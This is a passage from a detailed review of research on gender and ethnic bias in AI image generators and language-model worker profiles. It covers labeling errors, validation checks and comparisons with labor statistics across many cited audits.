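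Correcting a share also widens its margin of error. With 100 images, an observed 14% has a margin of about 6.8 percentage points either way. Applying the correction to both ends of that range gives −3.5% to 13.5%, so the auditor can conclude only that the real share is below about 14%.

Lyu and colleagues' figures suggest that FairFace's errors most distort the results for jobs drawn mainly as women. A job drawn with 5% women would be measured at about 6%, but one drawn with 95% women would be measured at about 84%. Labeling errors alone could therefore look like a shift toward men and make a generator's images of nurses and librarians seem less stereotyped than they are.

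Very large skews are harder to attribute to classifier error. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), the ethnic mix of faces from eight models differed from the reference by a total variation distance of 0.23 to 0.81. The FairFace classifier would have to misclassify at least 23% of the faces to produce even the smallest gap by itself.

### What a validation check can detect

Most audits compare some of their labels with human judgments, but these checks vary in how informative they are. In Gupta and Brown's study, one author reviewed 50 images and agreed with DeepFace on 48. With so few images, DeepFace's accuracy could be anywhere from about 86% to 99%, but the check still rules out a gross failure. DeepFace labeled 76.4% of all the study's Stable Diffusion figures as men. If the generators had drawn equal numbers of men and women, about 13 of the 50 labels should have been wrong.

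The same check gives little information about accuracy on women, because a random sample of 50 images would contain only about 12 that DeepFace labeled as women. DeepFace's accuracy on women was about 86% if both mistakes were women labeled as men, and could have been 100% if neither was. Gupta and Brown acknowledge the small sample and the lack of a second reviewer. They ran DeepFace in a mode that returns a label even when it finds no face, which makes it hard to verify their statement that every image contained a detected face.

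*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) used a language model to classify gender in generated images and compared its answers with one person's on 140 images. They agreed on 135, with a kappa of 0.92. The disagreements were mostly over images with ambiguous cues, such as a hidden face, where the person was more willing to infer a gender. The model could answer only whether or not the figure was a man, so unclear figures counted as "not a man". This would make a generator that hides many faces look less male-dominated.

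A single reviewer cannot show whether other people would read the same figures differently, so *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) used three annotators on 1,200 images. The annotators agreed closely with one another (a multi-rater kappa of 0.89) and somewhat less with the automated labels (0.82). The difference suggests that some of the labeling program's errors went beyond ordinary human disagreement.

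But these figures average over many traits, including lighting and camera angle, so they do not give an error rate for gender. The annotators rated how often each trait appeared in a set of ten images, so if the program mislabeled one man and one woman in the same set, the count for each gender would still be right.

Kolli and colleagues ran a second check with prompts that named the trait, such as "a photo of a male bartender", and the automated labels matched the prompt 90.2% of the time. Some of the mismatches may come from the generator, since models can ignore an explicit request, as Dai and colleagues found in *IMPLICIT-Bench* when they asked Qwen-Image for a female mover. A more serious limitation is that Kolli and colleagues chose traits that were already dominant for each job, so a judge that guessed from the job alone would have scored well. They acknowledge that their judge, GPT-5-mini,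 may have occupational stereotypes. A better test for these would compare its error rates on images of female mechanics and male nurses with those on images of male mechanics and female nurses.

### What happens to the unclear images

Discarding unclear images skews the measured share of women unless men and women are equally likely to be unclear. Suppose half the figures are women, and the labeler gives a clear label to 90% of the men but only 60% of the women, perhaps because it relies on long hair to identify women and the women are wearing helmets. Women then make up 40% of the labeled figures, even if every label is correct. The error formula cannot correct this, because the discarded women are not counted.

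An auditor can instead report how much the discarded images could change the result. Lyu and colleagues' annotators labeled about 64% of images male, 24% female and 12% unclear. Women were about 28% of the clear images, but their share of all the images could be from 24% to 37%, depending on the gender of the unclear figures. The real range is narrower, because some of the unclear images show no person.

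Strict filters can also inflate a skew. Lyu and colleagues tested a version of CLIP that discards an image unless it gives one gender a probability of at least 90%. It discarded 81% of the clear images and overstated one generator's bias score by 27%, which moved that generator from the least biased of three to the second most biased. Part of the problem is that the score averages the absolute difference between men's and women's shares for each prompt, and small samples produce large differences by chance. A perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.18 on average with 20 images per prompt, but about 0.38 with four.

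Girrbach and colleagues discarded 302,829 images because nobody's gender was clear. When they inspected a sample of these, they found blurred, distant or covered figures, along with infants and nonhuman creatures. They also dropped every image that showed both a man and a woman, which excluded the most gender-balanced images. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, who study group scenes, keep such images and measure the diversity within each one.

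Dong and Wang recommend adding up a classifier's raw scores instead of assigning each image to a category. If ten figures each have a 60% score for "man", a yes-or-no rule counts ten men, while the scores add up to six. The total is reliable only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 60% of figures with a 60% score look like men to human viewers.

### Comparing images without labeling people

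In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni and colleagues tried to avoid assigning a gender or ethnicity to each figure. They first had Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2 generate images of people whose identity the prompt stated. The prompts used the template "Photo portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work", combining 17 ethnicity phrases with four gender phrases ("man", "woman", "non-binary person" and the unspecified "person"). The 68 combinations produced 2,040 reference images.

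They then turned each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. They used BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures. Asking it about the person made the embedding focus more on the figure than CLIP's image embeddings did. An algorithm sorted the reference images into 24 clusters, and the researchers described each cluster by the most common phrases in the prompts for its images. They also generated images for 146 jobs and assigned each image to a cluster.

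One cluster, whose most common phrases were "man", "White" and "Caucasian" or didn't specify gender, contained 40.1% of all the job images. Four large clusters with "woman" among their most common phrases together contained 25.5%. The method can also detect combinations of gender and ethnicity. For example, none of DALL-E 2's 210 images for "laboratory technician" fell into the cluster most strongly associated with Black women.

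To compare the generated images with the US workforce, Luccioni and colleagues ranked the jobs by the share of workers who are women and divided them into fifths. For each fifth, the table gives women's average share of the workforce and the percentage of images in clusters associated with "woman".

| Jobs, by women's share | Workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
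| Lowest fifth | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Highest fifth | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the workforce figures at both extremes but fell well short in the more balanced jobs, while DALL-E 2 fell short in all of them. In the jobs with the most Black workers, where they made up 22.1% of the workforce, 16.8% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images and 4.5% of DALL-E 2's fell in clusters associated with "Black". DALL-E 2's figure hardly varied with the job, staying between 3.4% and 5.3% in every fifth of the jobs. Luccioni and colleagues also tested 11 other systems derived from Stable Diffusion and found that their diversity varied with how developers had adapted them.

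As a separate check, one program wrote captions for the job images and another answered the question "What word best describes this person's appearance?" Among captions with a gendered word, 38% mentioned women for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL-E 2. Women make up an average of 47% of workers in the same jobs. The models ranked in the same order as in the cluster analysis. Almost all the captions contained a gendered word, but fewer than half of the one-word answers did, so a count based on the answers leaves out most of the images.

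Clustering makes the measurements less precise. A cluster associated with "woman" also contains images from other prompts, including "non-binary person", so the 32.2% in the table is not a count of women and its gap from 47.1% is only approximate. The reference images also come from the generators under test. If a generator draws Black women in a stereotyped way when the prompt names them, a less stereotyped Black woman in a job image could be assigned to another cluster. The researchers also still had to decide which clusters to associate with women. Dong and Wang think the method avoids some of the problems of direct classification, but doubt that any audit can avoid interpreting gender. The method is most useful for comparing generators and finding combinations that a two-way label would miss.

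### Objections to the categories

Critics argue that automatic gender labels misgender people, treat gender as something visible and leave out anyone who is neither a man nor a woman. Dong and Wang agree that such labels are *illegitimate* because they restrict people's ability to define their own gender, but argue that measurements using them can still be *valid*. A generated figure cannot suffer from being misgendered, and the only gender it has is perceived gender. Counting figures that look like men can therefore show that a model leaves women out. Such a count cannot measure discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people, and it still reinforces the two categories. Dong and Wang accept the practice only where it brings a benefit that researchers could not reasonably get another way.

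Girrbach and colleagues tested adding "nonbinary" to the possible answers. Their labeling model assigned it to 332 of about 5.7 million figures. They conclude that generators do not produce features that clearly indicate a nonbinary gender, but note that multimodal models rarely account for nonbinary gender, which could also explain the low count.

Luccioni and colleagues raise a similar objection to ethnic labels, arguing that appearance cannot determine a person's ethnicity. The usual reply is that an audit measures perceived ethnicity, which is what affects viewers, but different viewers may perceive the same image differently. Few audits check ethnic labels as carefully as gender labels. Gupta and Brown, for instance, report the ethnic mix of their images, but their 50-image review covered only gender.

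*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) classifies images by race and also measures skin tone directly, using a standard color scale called CIELAB. The skin tone measure needs no ethnic categories and can show how much skin tone varies within a group, including when a model draws everyone in the group with light skin. But lighting changes the measured color, and skin tone cannot stand in for ethnicity, since people of the same ethnicity can have very different skin tones.

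Labor statistics use the ethnicity that workers report for themselves, while auditors record how a figure in an image looks. Some workers who describe themselves as Latino would look white to an auditor, so even a model that reproduced the workforce exactly would appear to draw too few Latino workers when compared with those statistics.

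## Images of workers compared with labor statistics

Auditors consistently find that image generators show more men in male-dominated jobs than labor statistics report. Results conflict for jobs that women dominate. In some audits every nurse is a woman, while in another most of the figures in female-dominated jobs are men. The conflict comes partly from real differences between models and partly from the audits' prompts, labels and choice of jobs.

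*Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) made an early comparison of generated images with labor statistics. Naik and Nushi generated 50 images per job with DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion, and paid three people to label each image. They dropped jobs such as truck driver because the models tended to draw the truck without the driver. For the remaining jobs, women's share of the images correlated closely with their share of the US workforce in 2022 (0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion). But the two shares were within 5 percentage points of each other in only eight of 43 jobs for DALL-E 2 and seven for Stable Diffusion. Small samples explain part of this, since with 50 images per job even a perfectly accurate model would miss by more than 5 points in up to half of the jobs. Both models missed by that much in more than 80%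 of them.

When the prompt named only a "person", men made up 70% of DALL-E 2's images but only 28% of Stable Diffusion's. Stable Diffusion also overrepresented women among pilots and police officers compared with labor statistics. Naik and Nushi used "a portrait of" for DALL-E 2 and "a photo of" for Stable Diffusion, so wording may account for some of the difference between the models.

### Thirteen commercial models

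In the summer of 2025, Contreras tested 13 commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1, Google's Imagen 4 and Amazon's Nova Canvas, on 75 jobs. Each model produced one image per job, except for ten requests that Amazon's two models refused. A third of the jobs were stereotypically male, a third stereotypically female and a third neither.

| Jobs | Men in images | Men in US workforce | Men in world workforce |
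|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 93.0% | 81.1% | 84.5% |
| Neither | 68.3% | 49.8% | 52.8% |
| Stereotypically female | 22.5% | 17.0% | 19.7% |

The share of men in the images exceeds their share of the US workforce by about 12 percentage points in male-typed jobs, 19 in neutral jobs and 6 in female-typed jobs.

Contreras reports the opposite result for female-typed jobs, with the share of men 5.61 percentage points lower in the models' images than in the US statistics. That can't be right, because the lowest difference for any of these jobs is −60.42 points. If negative values meant fewer men, men would have to make up more than 60% of the workers in that job, but their highest share in any of these jobs is 47.25%. The minus sign must therefore mean that the share of men was higher in the images than in the workforce. The average difference is also small enough to be due to chance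 (p = 0.15).

The pattern looks more like a shift toward men than a general exaggeration of stereotypes. Contreras concludes that the models amplify occupational stereotypes, which is true of the male-typed jobs. But in female-typed jobs the models did not draw fewer men than the workforce, as they would have if they exaggerated stereotypes in general. On the log-odds scale, a line through the three group averages has a slope of about 1.26, which is mild exaggeration, and would turn a balanced workforce into 68% men, which is a substantial shift.

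The images correlate with the US workforce at 0.87, as Stable Diffusion's did in 2023, but most of this correlation comes from the large differences between the three groups of jobs. Within each group, the correlation is only 0.39 to 0.55. Each job has at most 13 images, so the margin of error for a single job can reach 27 percentage points.

The models also differed. Runway's Gen-4 showed men in 96% of its images of male-typed jobs and 4% of its images of female-typed jobs, compared with 64% and 38% for Nova Canvas. Both showed men in just under half of their images overall, so counting men across all the images would have made the two models look equally balanced. The percentages are rough because each group had only about 25 images, but the difference between the models is too large to be noise.

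Contreras works for Aymara, the company that sells the testing software, and has not published the full set of prompts. The labor figures are another weak point, because Contreras had four language models look them up and took the median of their answers. The answers for a given job typically varied by about 4 points, but similar answers can still be wrong. A consistent error of that size could account for most of the 6-point gap in female-typed jobs, but not for the larger gaps in the other two groups.

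### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown found far more men in images of female-typed jobs than in the actual workforce. Their 8,000 images cover 20 jobs, and DeepFace labeled 76.4% of the figures as men. Women make up half of the workforce in these jobs on average, so images that matched the workforce would show about 50% men.

In the ten male-typed jobs, about 95% of the figures were men, compared with an average of 80% in the workforce. That is close to what Contreras found. In the ten female-typed jobs, men made up 57.6% of the figures, compared with 19% of the workforce. The gaps were larger for some individual jobs. Women were 22% of the social workers in images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, but are 82% of real social workers. In images from the later version, SDXL, 31% of hair stylists were women, compared with 92% in the workforce.

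Gupta and Brown count cleaners as a female-typed job, although women make up 46% of cleaners in their own workforce figures. The models drew 80% to 92% of cleaners as men. Leaving cleaners out slightly lowers men's share of the images of female-typed jobs, from 57.6% to about 54%.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* compares versions of Stable Diffusion, and whether the newest is fairer than the oldest depends on the measure. The average distance from parity barely changed, from 28.9 points in the oldest version, Stable Diffusion 1.5, to 29.1 in the newest, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The average workforce gap, however, shrank from 27 points to 20, partly because the newest version drew more women as teachers and social workers. SDXL, which came between them, did worst on both measures.

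The assessment of pilot images also depends on the reference used. The three older versions drew 80% to 88% of pilots as men and the newest drew 98%, which Gupta and Brown call a regression. Men hold 91% of pilot jobs in their data, so the older versions drew slightly too few men and the newest drew too many.

### Why the results for female-typed jobs disagree

The disagreement is easiest to examine for nurses, because several audits include them. For *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) generated 15,000 images of five hospital jobs with six open models and labeled every image by eye. All 3,000 nurses were women, whereas 35% to 42% of the nurses in Gupta and Brown's images were men.

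SDXL is the only model both studies tested. It drew no men among 500 nurses for Vandewiele and colleagues, but 40 among 100 for Gupta and Brown, a difference too large to be due to chance. Results in two other audits are closer to those of Vandewiele and colleagues. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) generated 50 nurses with SDXL, and all were women. In *T2IBias*, Sufian, Distante and colleagues (2025) had nine people label 100 images per job from each of five models, and nearly all of SDXL's nurses were women.

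Prompt wording is unlikely to explain the difference between the studies' results. Sufian and colleagues used the prompt "A photo of a nurse", which was also one of Gupta and Brown's five wordings. If that prompt produced only women in Gupta and Brown's test, their other four would have had to produce men about half the time to match their overall result. Vandewiele and colleagues tried five kinds of portrait, such as "corporate" and "beautiful", and none produced a male nurse.

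DeepFace may have mislabeled women as men, and Gupta and Brown's check of 50 images was too small to catch mistakes concentrated among images of nurses. Image size is another possible cause, because Gupta and Brown generated their Stable Diffusion images at 512 × 512 pixels, while Vandewiele and colleagues used 1024 × 1024. Gupta and Brown have not released their images, but they have published their settings, so other researchers could recreate the images of nurses and label them by eye. Until someone does, their figure of 57.6% men in female-typed jobs is doubtful. Their results for male-typed jobs are more reliable, because those images include few women who could be mislabeled as men.

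Models also differ widely from one another. In *The Digital Mirror*, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) sorted jobs by women's share of the Finnish workforce and requested four images per job from both Ideogram and OpenAI's DALL-E 3. In jobs where over 90% of workers are women, Ideogram drew 98% women and DALL-E 3 drew 47%. In jobs where women are 40% to 60% of the workforce, the figures were 48% and 3%. Ideogram's percentage of women fell within the real range in all five groups of jobs, though four images per job are too few to show that it was accurate for any single job.

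Even the same model can give opposite results. Hammad and Sowah found that DALL-E 3 drew mostly women for 28 of 30 jobs, with women making up 78% of CEOs and 73% of pilots. They used OpenAI's programming interface, where the system rewrote their prompts and often added a gender, while Leppälampi and colleagues used ChatGPT. An audit of a commercial product therefore tests both the model and any processing the company applies to prompts before they reach it.

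Prompt wording has little effect on the share of men in images of nurses but can change it greatly for other jobs. Vandewiele and colleagues found that the model FLUX.1-dev drew 17% of surgeons as men when asked for a plain portrait, 67% for a "corporate" portrait and 5% for a "beautiful" one. Adding "beautiful" did not raise the share of men in any of the 30 combinations of model and job. The researchers' conclusion that "corporate" favors men holds mainly for FLUX. In another model, HiDream, the word cut the share of men among hospital directors from 72% to 25%.

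The Midjourney test in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* points to a similar effect. When a description of the work replaced the job title, the gender of the person shown changed for 15 of 67 jobs. Thirteen of them, including firefighter and astronaut, changed from a man to a woman, while florist and interior designer changed from a woman to a man. Each wording had only one image per job, so some of these changes are probably random, but chance would rarely produce a split as uneven as 13 to 2 (p = 0.007). A description can also fit more than one job, as with the one for a doctor, "someone who helps people in hospital", which fits a nurse equally well.

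Given job titles as prompts, Midjourney drew women for 11 of the 67 jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes women's share of workers for eight of these 11. Women are the majority in seven of the eight and make up 41% of newscasters, the remaining job. The list of 11 jobs does not show how many other female-dominated jobs Midjourney drew as men.

Sample size matters most when an audit finds no images of a particular group. *Prompting Away Stereotypes* (2025) reports that all ten nurses generated by the model Grok-2 were women. In the US, 87% of nurses are women, so an accurate model would produce only women in a set of ten about a quarter of the time. The 3,000 nurses in the hospital study are far stronger evidence, because an accurate set would have included about 390 men.

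### Newer models

Most of the models in these audits date from 2025 or earlier. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) tested GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 on prompts about software engineers. Both models' images were less skewed toward men when they showed groups rather than one person. GPT Image 2's group scenes had no significant skew, while Imagen 4's had a much smaller one than its single figures. Audits usually request one person because single figures are easier to label, so they may overstate the skew in pictures of teams.

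*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) covers 27 systems, including GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. But 30,240 of its 51,300 images come from prompts that name the worker's sex. Those images can show how the models depict men and women in a job, but not which sex the models draw by default. The study also covers only eight jobs, so neither of these studies can show whether the newest models still shift toward men across a wide range of work.

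### Perceived ethnicity

For many jobs, the early models' images showed no members of some groups. Naik and Nushi found no Black workers in DALL-E 2's images for 72% of the jobs, and none in Stable Diffusion's for 37%. If 10% of the workers in a job are Black, an accurate model would produce a set of 50 images with no Black workers only about once in 200 attempts.

More recent models vary widely in the people they depict. Sufian and colleagues found that 95% to 99% of the figures generated by Qwen-Image, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were East Asian in every job except politician, where 98% were white. Kandinsky 3.0 generated mostly white figures, but 75% of its caregivers were Black. Qwen-Image mostly defaults to one group regardless of the job, while Kandinsky seems to associate caregiving with Black people. An auditor would have to look at jobs other than caregiver to distinguish these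 two problems.

Mucher and colleagues compared the perceived race of people in the images with US Census data and found that images of software developers matched the data fairly closely. Black and Hispanic people are scarce both in those images and in the profession. In other jobs, the images showed too many Asian CEOs and actors but too few Asian nail technicians.

### Matching a prompt to a labor category

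Comparing images with the workforce requires a labor category that means the same thing as the prompt, and some jobs don't have one. Gupta and Brown discuss two difficult cases, "cleaner" and "scientist". The table compares their images with the labor categories they mention. Each gap shows how many percentage points women's share of the images falls below their share of the category, as a range from the best of the four models to the worst.

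| Prompt | Women in images | Labor category | Women in category | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 8–20% | Janitors and building cleaners | 29% | 9–21 |
| | | Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 89% | 69–81 |
| | | Both combined | 46% | 26–38 |
| Scientist | 1–18% | Physicists | about 20% | 2–19 |
| | | Biologists | about 50% | 32–49 |
| | | Psychologists | about 75% | 57–74 |
| | | All scientists | 48% | 30–47 |

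For cleaners, the gap runs in the same direction in every row, but its size varies greatly. The combined figure of 46% women describes neither janitors nor housekeepers. If a model drew only janitors when prompted for a "cleaner" and matched the real share of women in that job exactly, 29% of the people it drew would be women, and an auditor using the combined figure would report a shortfall of 17 points. Separate prompts for "an office janitor" and "a hotel housekeeper" would avoid the problem. Sorting the existing images by what the people in them are doing would be riskier, since a model might put women in hotel rooms and men in offices because of the same stereotype.

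Gupta and Brown write that these ambiguities don't change the direction of their findings. That is true for cleaners, but not quite for scientists. In the model that produced the most images of women, 18% of scientists were women, which with 100 images is statistically indistinguishable from the 20% among physicists. The images could therefore be accurate if "scientist" means a physicist, but they would still underrepresent women in science as a whole, which includes biologists and psychologists, who are more often women.

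Some jobs have no usable figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has no category for babysitters, so Gupta and Brown used the figure for childcare workers, a broader group. The bureau also withholds percentages for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, which in 2025 included floral designers.

### Country, year and career stage

Most audits use American labor statistics, even though people use the models in many countries. Contreras also compared the images with worldwide figures, which reduced the measured excess of men from 12 points to 8 in male-typed jobs and from 6 to 3 in female-typed ones.

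*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) tested five models with German and English prompts for 151 jobs. Unlike earlier studies that used US data, it found no larger gender skew in the images than in the German workforce. For technical jobs, four of the five models drew a smaller share of men than the German workforce has in those jobs.

These results do not show that the models suit Germany better. Klassert and colleagues compared broad sectors rather than individual jobs, and matched the sectors only approximately. Sector averages can hide exaggeration, since a model that drew every nurse as a woman and every surgeon as a man could still match the average for health care. The study's German prompts also included explicitly feminine job titles, such as *Buchhalterin* for a female accountant, which would raise the share of women in any totals that include those prompts.

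The language of a prompt may also affect which country's workforce is the right reference. When Klassert and colleagues switched their prompts from English to German, the share of white faces generated by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium rose from 68% to 97%, which they treat as a stronger bias. A user writing in German might reasonably expect people who look like the population of Germany, but people in other countries also write in German, and Germany's own workforce is not uniformly white.

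The year of the statistics matters less, at least over short periods. Gupta and Brown's figures for 2023 and the 2025 figures in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* both put women at 87% of nurses and 92% of hairdressers. For teachers they give 74% and 79%, but the two studies used different categories of teacher, which probably explains more of the difference than the two-year gap does.

The career stage covered by the labor data can matter much more. *Seeing Is Believing* compared images of doctors in 30 specialties with recruitment data from the National Health Service in England. Men made up 82% of the images but 47% of the doctors in the data, a gap of 35 percentage points. Women may make up a larger share of new recruits than of doctors already working, and a prompt for "a surgeon" could refer to either group. Hammad and Sowah cite 39% women among all doctors, or 61% men, which would reduce the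 gap to 21 points. That figure comes from a different source and covers a different mix of specialties, so the comparison is inexact, but men remain well over-represented.

The share of men in generated images also varies with seniority. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* examined 4,400 images of staff in anesthesia, pain medicine and intensive care. Men made up 68.5% of the figures on average, but up to 90% in leadership roles. Judging whether 90% is an exaggeration requires knowing the share of men among real department heads, not just in the whole profession. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (Choi, Chung and Sun, 2026) included both trainees and fully qualified specialists in critical care, so researchers can compare each rank with its real counterpart.

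Leppälampi and colleagues similarly compared images of students and professors in 11 fields. Ideogram drew 45% of students and 70% of professors as men, while DALL-E 3 drew 98% of both as men. Ideogram's difference could reflect the smaller share of women in older generations of academics, but DALL-E 3's result could reflect reality only if nearly all students in those fields were men.

### Findings that survive a change of reference

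The models in the hospital study drew 3,000 nurses without a single man, which underrepresents male nurses under any realistic reference. The result could match labor statistics only for a country or career stage in which almost no nurses are men. The study's result for surgeons is nearly as robust. Five of the six models drew 92% to 100% of surgeons as men, compared with 78% in the US figures that Gupta and Brown use and 83% in a British figure that Vandewiele and colleagues cite. The sixth model, FLUX, drew mostly women and so underrepresented men relative to both figures.

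Contreras's results for male-typed and neutral jobs also hold whether the images are compared with American or worldwide figures. The result for female-typed jobs is weaker because the excess of men is only 3 points against worldwide figures and could be due to chance against either set. The evidence that many models overrepresent men is therefore stronger than the evidence that models generally exaggerate the majority in every job.

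Other findings depend on whether the auditor compares the images with an equal split or with the actual workforce. In *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, men made up 69% of the generated figures, compared with 73% of ophthalmologists in the US and 71% in Canada. The images are skewed relative to an equal split but slightly more balanced than either workforce. The models that Gupta and Brown tested depicted 97% to 100% of construction workers as men, which is almost as far from an equal split as possible but close to the actual share of 96%.

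## Written profiles of workers

A language model's written profile of a worker can include the person's gender and ethnicity, so nobody has to infer them from a picture. This eliminates labeling errors and the need to discard unclear images. Text is also easy to produce in bulk, and with 10,000 profiles, the margin of error for a share of 50% is about 1 percentage point.

Asking a language model for details such as a worker's gender may itself change the answer. An image generator gives a nurse some appearance even if the prompt doesn't mention gender. But a language model filling in a field labeled "gender" must address the subject directly, and developers often train such models to be careful with sensitive topics.

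### One gender per job

Van der Linden and colleagues sent the prompt "Generate a profile for: [career term] in the United States" to GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. Each profile had seven fields: name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. Because the prompt names the country, American labor statistics are a natural reference. For each of 41 jobs, the researchers collected 1,000 profiles from DeepSeek and 10,000 from each of the other models. They report a total of over 1.5 million profiles, but these numbers add up to only about 1.27 million. All the profiles come from one prompt wording, so other requests could give different results.

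The models mostly gave profiles for the same job the same gender. In the median job, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender, while the most common gender made up 99% of GPT-4's profiles and 89% of Gemini's. Gemini still gave more than 90% of profiles one gender in 20 of the 41 jobs. Average entropy, which is higher when genders are more evenly mixed, ranged from 0.15 for Mistral to 0.45 for Gemini, compared with 0.66 in the workforce.

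The majority gender in the profiles usually matched the majority in the workforce, but it was reversed in 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model. In 20 of these reversals, a male-dominated job had mostly female profiles. Women are 23% of American chefs, for example, but 59% to 100% of the chefs in the four models' profiles. Gemini had the most reversals, with ten. In its profiles, women were 78% of engineers and 85% of software developers, compared with 15% and 20% in the workforce. Van der Linden and colleagues link these high shares to Google's efforts to diversify its outputs.

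Some reversals matter less than others. Women are 46% of doctors, so a model that made every doctor a woman would be off by 54 points, only 8 more than one that made every doctor a man. Most of that error comes from giving all doctors the same gender. The reversal matters more for engineers, where Gemini was off by 63 points but making them all men would have been off by only 15.

The models also tended to give workers in the same job the same ethnicity. In the median job, the most common ethnic group made up 97% of DeepSeek's profiles, 86% of Mistral's, 79% of GPT-4's and 62% of Gemini's. Gemini's average entropy for ethnicity almost equaled that of the workforce, but it described 99.9% of housekeepers and 96.0% of cooks as Hispanic. All four models overstated the Hispanic share of housekeepers, by about 48 percentage points on average, which implies that roughly half of real housekeepers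 are Hispanic.

Some extreme results don't match a familiar stereotype. A stereotype about Asian people and science might explain why Mistral overrepresented Asian biologists by 87 points, but it would hardly explain why DeepSeek overrepresented Asian librarians by 82.

### Where the average and the regression disagree

To separate shift from exaggeration, van der Linden and colleagues fitted a curve through the 41 jobs and measured each group's shift at its median share of the workforce. The table compares these shifts with the plain average of the workforce gaps, in percentage points.

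| Group | Plain average | All models, regression | GPT-4 | Gemini | Mistral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −32.1 | −23.7 | −44.3 | −34.6 | −17.7 |
| Black | −9 | −10.8 | −10.9 | −10.8 | −11.1 | −10.6 |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9.4 | +4.7 | +6.8 | +12.5 | −0.5 |
| Asian | +12 | +3.4 | −2.8 | +12.6 | −4.1 | −3.7 |
| Women | slightly positive | −6.1 | +10.7 | −7.6 | +6.9 | +9.1 |

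The results are most consistent for Black workers. Their median share of a job is about 11%, so a shift of −11 points means that the models left them out of a typical job almost entirely. They appear mainly in a few stereotyped jobs, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's profiles. Their slope is below 1 because the curve stays near zero for most jobs, although a slope below 1 would normally indicate that the models reduce stereotypes.

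For Asian workers, the plain average is +12 points, but three of the four models show a small negative shift. A few jobs in which nearly everyone is Asian raise the average. The models therefore overrepresent Asian workers in the profiles as a whole, but most models underrepresent them in a typical job.

The figures for women are harder to reconcile. The regression for all models together puts women at about 30% of profiles in a job where they are 36% of the workforce, a shift of −6.1 points. Yet three of the four models show positive shifts of 7 to 11 points, and the plain average across all four is about +5.

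The likely cause is the type of regression. Van der Linden and colleagues used a *robust* version, which gives less weight to jobs that would otherwise have an outsized influence on the curve. For Gemini, an ordinary regression puts women at 37% in the median job, slightly above the workforce figure, while the robust version puts them at 28%. The jobs given less weight probably include engineers and software developers, where Gemini overrepresented women the most. The same may have happened in the combined regression, but the paper gives no ordinary version for comparison.

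Even with the ordinary regression, it is unclear whether Gemini overrepresents or underrepresents women in a typical job. With only 41 jobs, the 95% interval for the share of women in the median job runs from about 27% to 49%. Women make up a somewhat larger share of the profiles as a whole than of the workforce, and the −6.1 estimate depends too much on the method to show that women are underrepresented in a typical job.

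The evidence that the models exaggerate gender differences between jobs is stronger, and the published slopes understate the exaggeration. The slopes are only 0.05 to 0.19 above 1, apparently because they average the curve's steepness over the whole range of jobs. If a curve rises from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, its average slope can't be much higher than this, however steep it is in the middle. The underlying coefficients show how much the models differ. Between a job where 30% of workers are women and one where 40% are, Gemini's fitted share of women rises from about 21% to 34%, while DeepSeek's rises from about 13% to 71%.

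### Hispanic workers and the "multi-race" finding

American labor statistics record Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, so their ethnic categories overlap. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) lists the official figures for cooks as 5.9% Asian, 17.7% Black, 69.4% white and 36.1% Hispanic, which add up to 129.1%. The three racial groups add up to 93%, so the excess comes from Hispanic cooks who are also counted under a race.

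Fewer than 1% of the models' profiles had more than one ethnic label, although the format allowed it. Van der Linden and colleagues call this a near-complete erasure of mixed-race identity. But their real "multi-race" share is the amount by which the four groups' total exceeds 100%, and they acknowledge in an appendix that this excess consists largely of Hispanic workers who also report a race. A model that describes a cook as "Hispanic" instead of "Hispanic and white" is using an ordinary shorthand. We can't tell from the official tables whether the models leave out people who are both Black and white, because the tables don't report that group by occupation.

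The overlap also makes white workers look more underrepresented than they are. If the groups added up to 100% in both the profiles and the statistics, the average gaps would sum to zero. Instead, the gaps (−31, −9, +17 and +12) sum to −11, so about 11 points of the apparent underrepresentation come from the way the statistics count people. Most Hispanic workers who are counted twice are probably also counted as white, which would make the real shortfall of white workers closer to 20 points than 31. The housekeeper result is unaffected, because the official Hispanic share includes Hispanic workers of every race.

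### Stories without a gender field

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) avoided asking for gender directly. They had OLMo 3, an open language model, write short life stories about people in 15 jobs, specifying only the job and whether the person had a university degree. A second model then inferred gender from names, titles and pronouns, which reintroduces some labeling error. In a separate set of stories whose prompts specified gender, the second model's label matched the specified gender 90.5% of the time.

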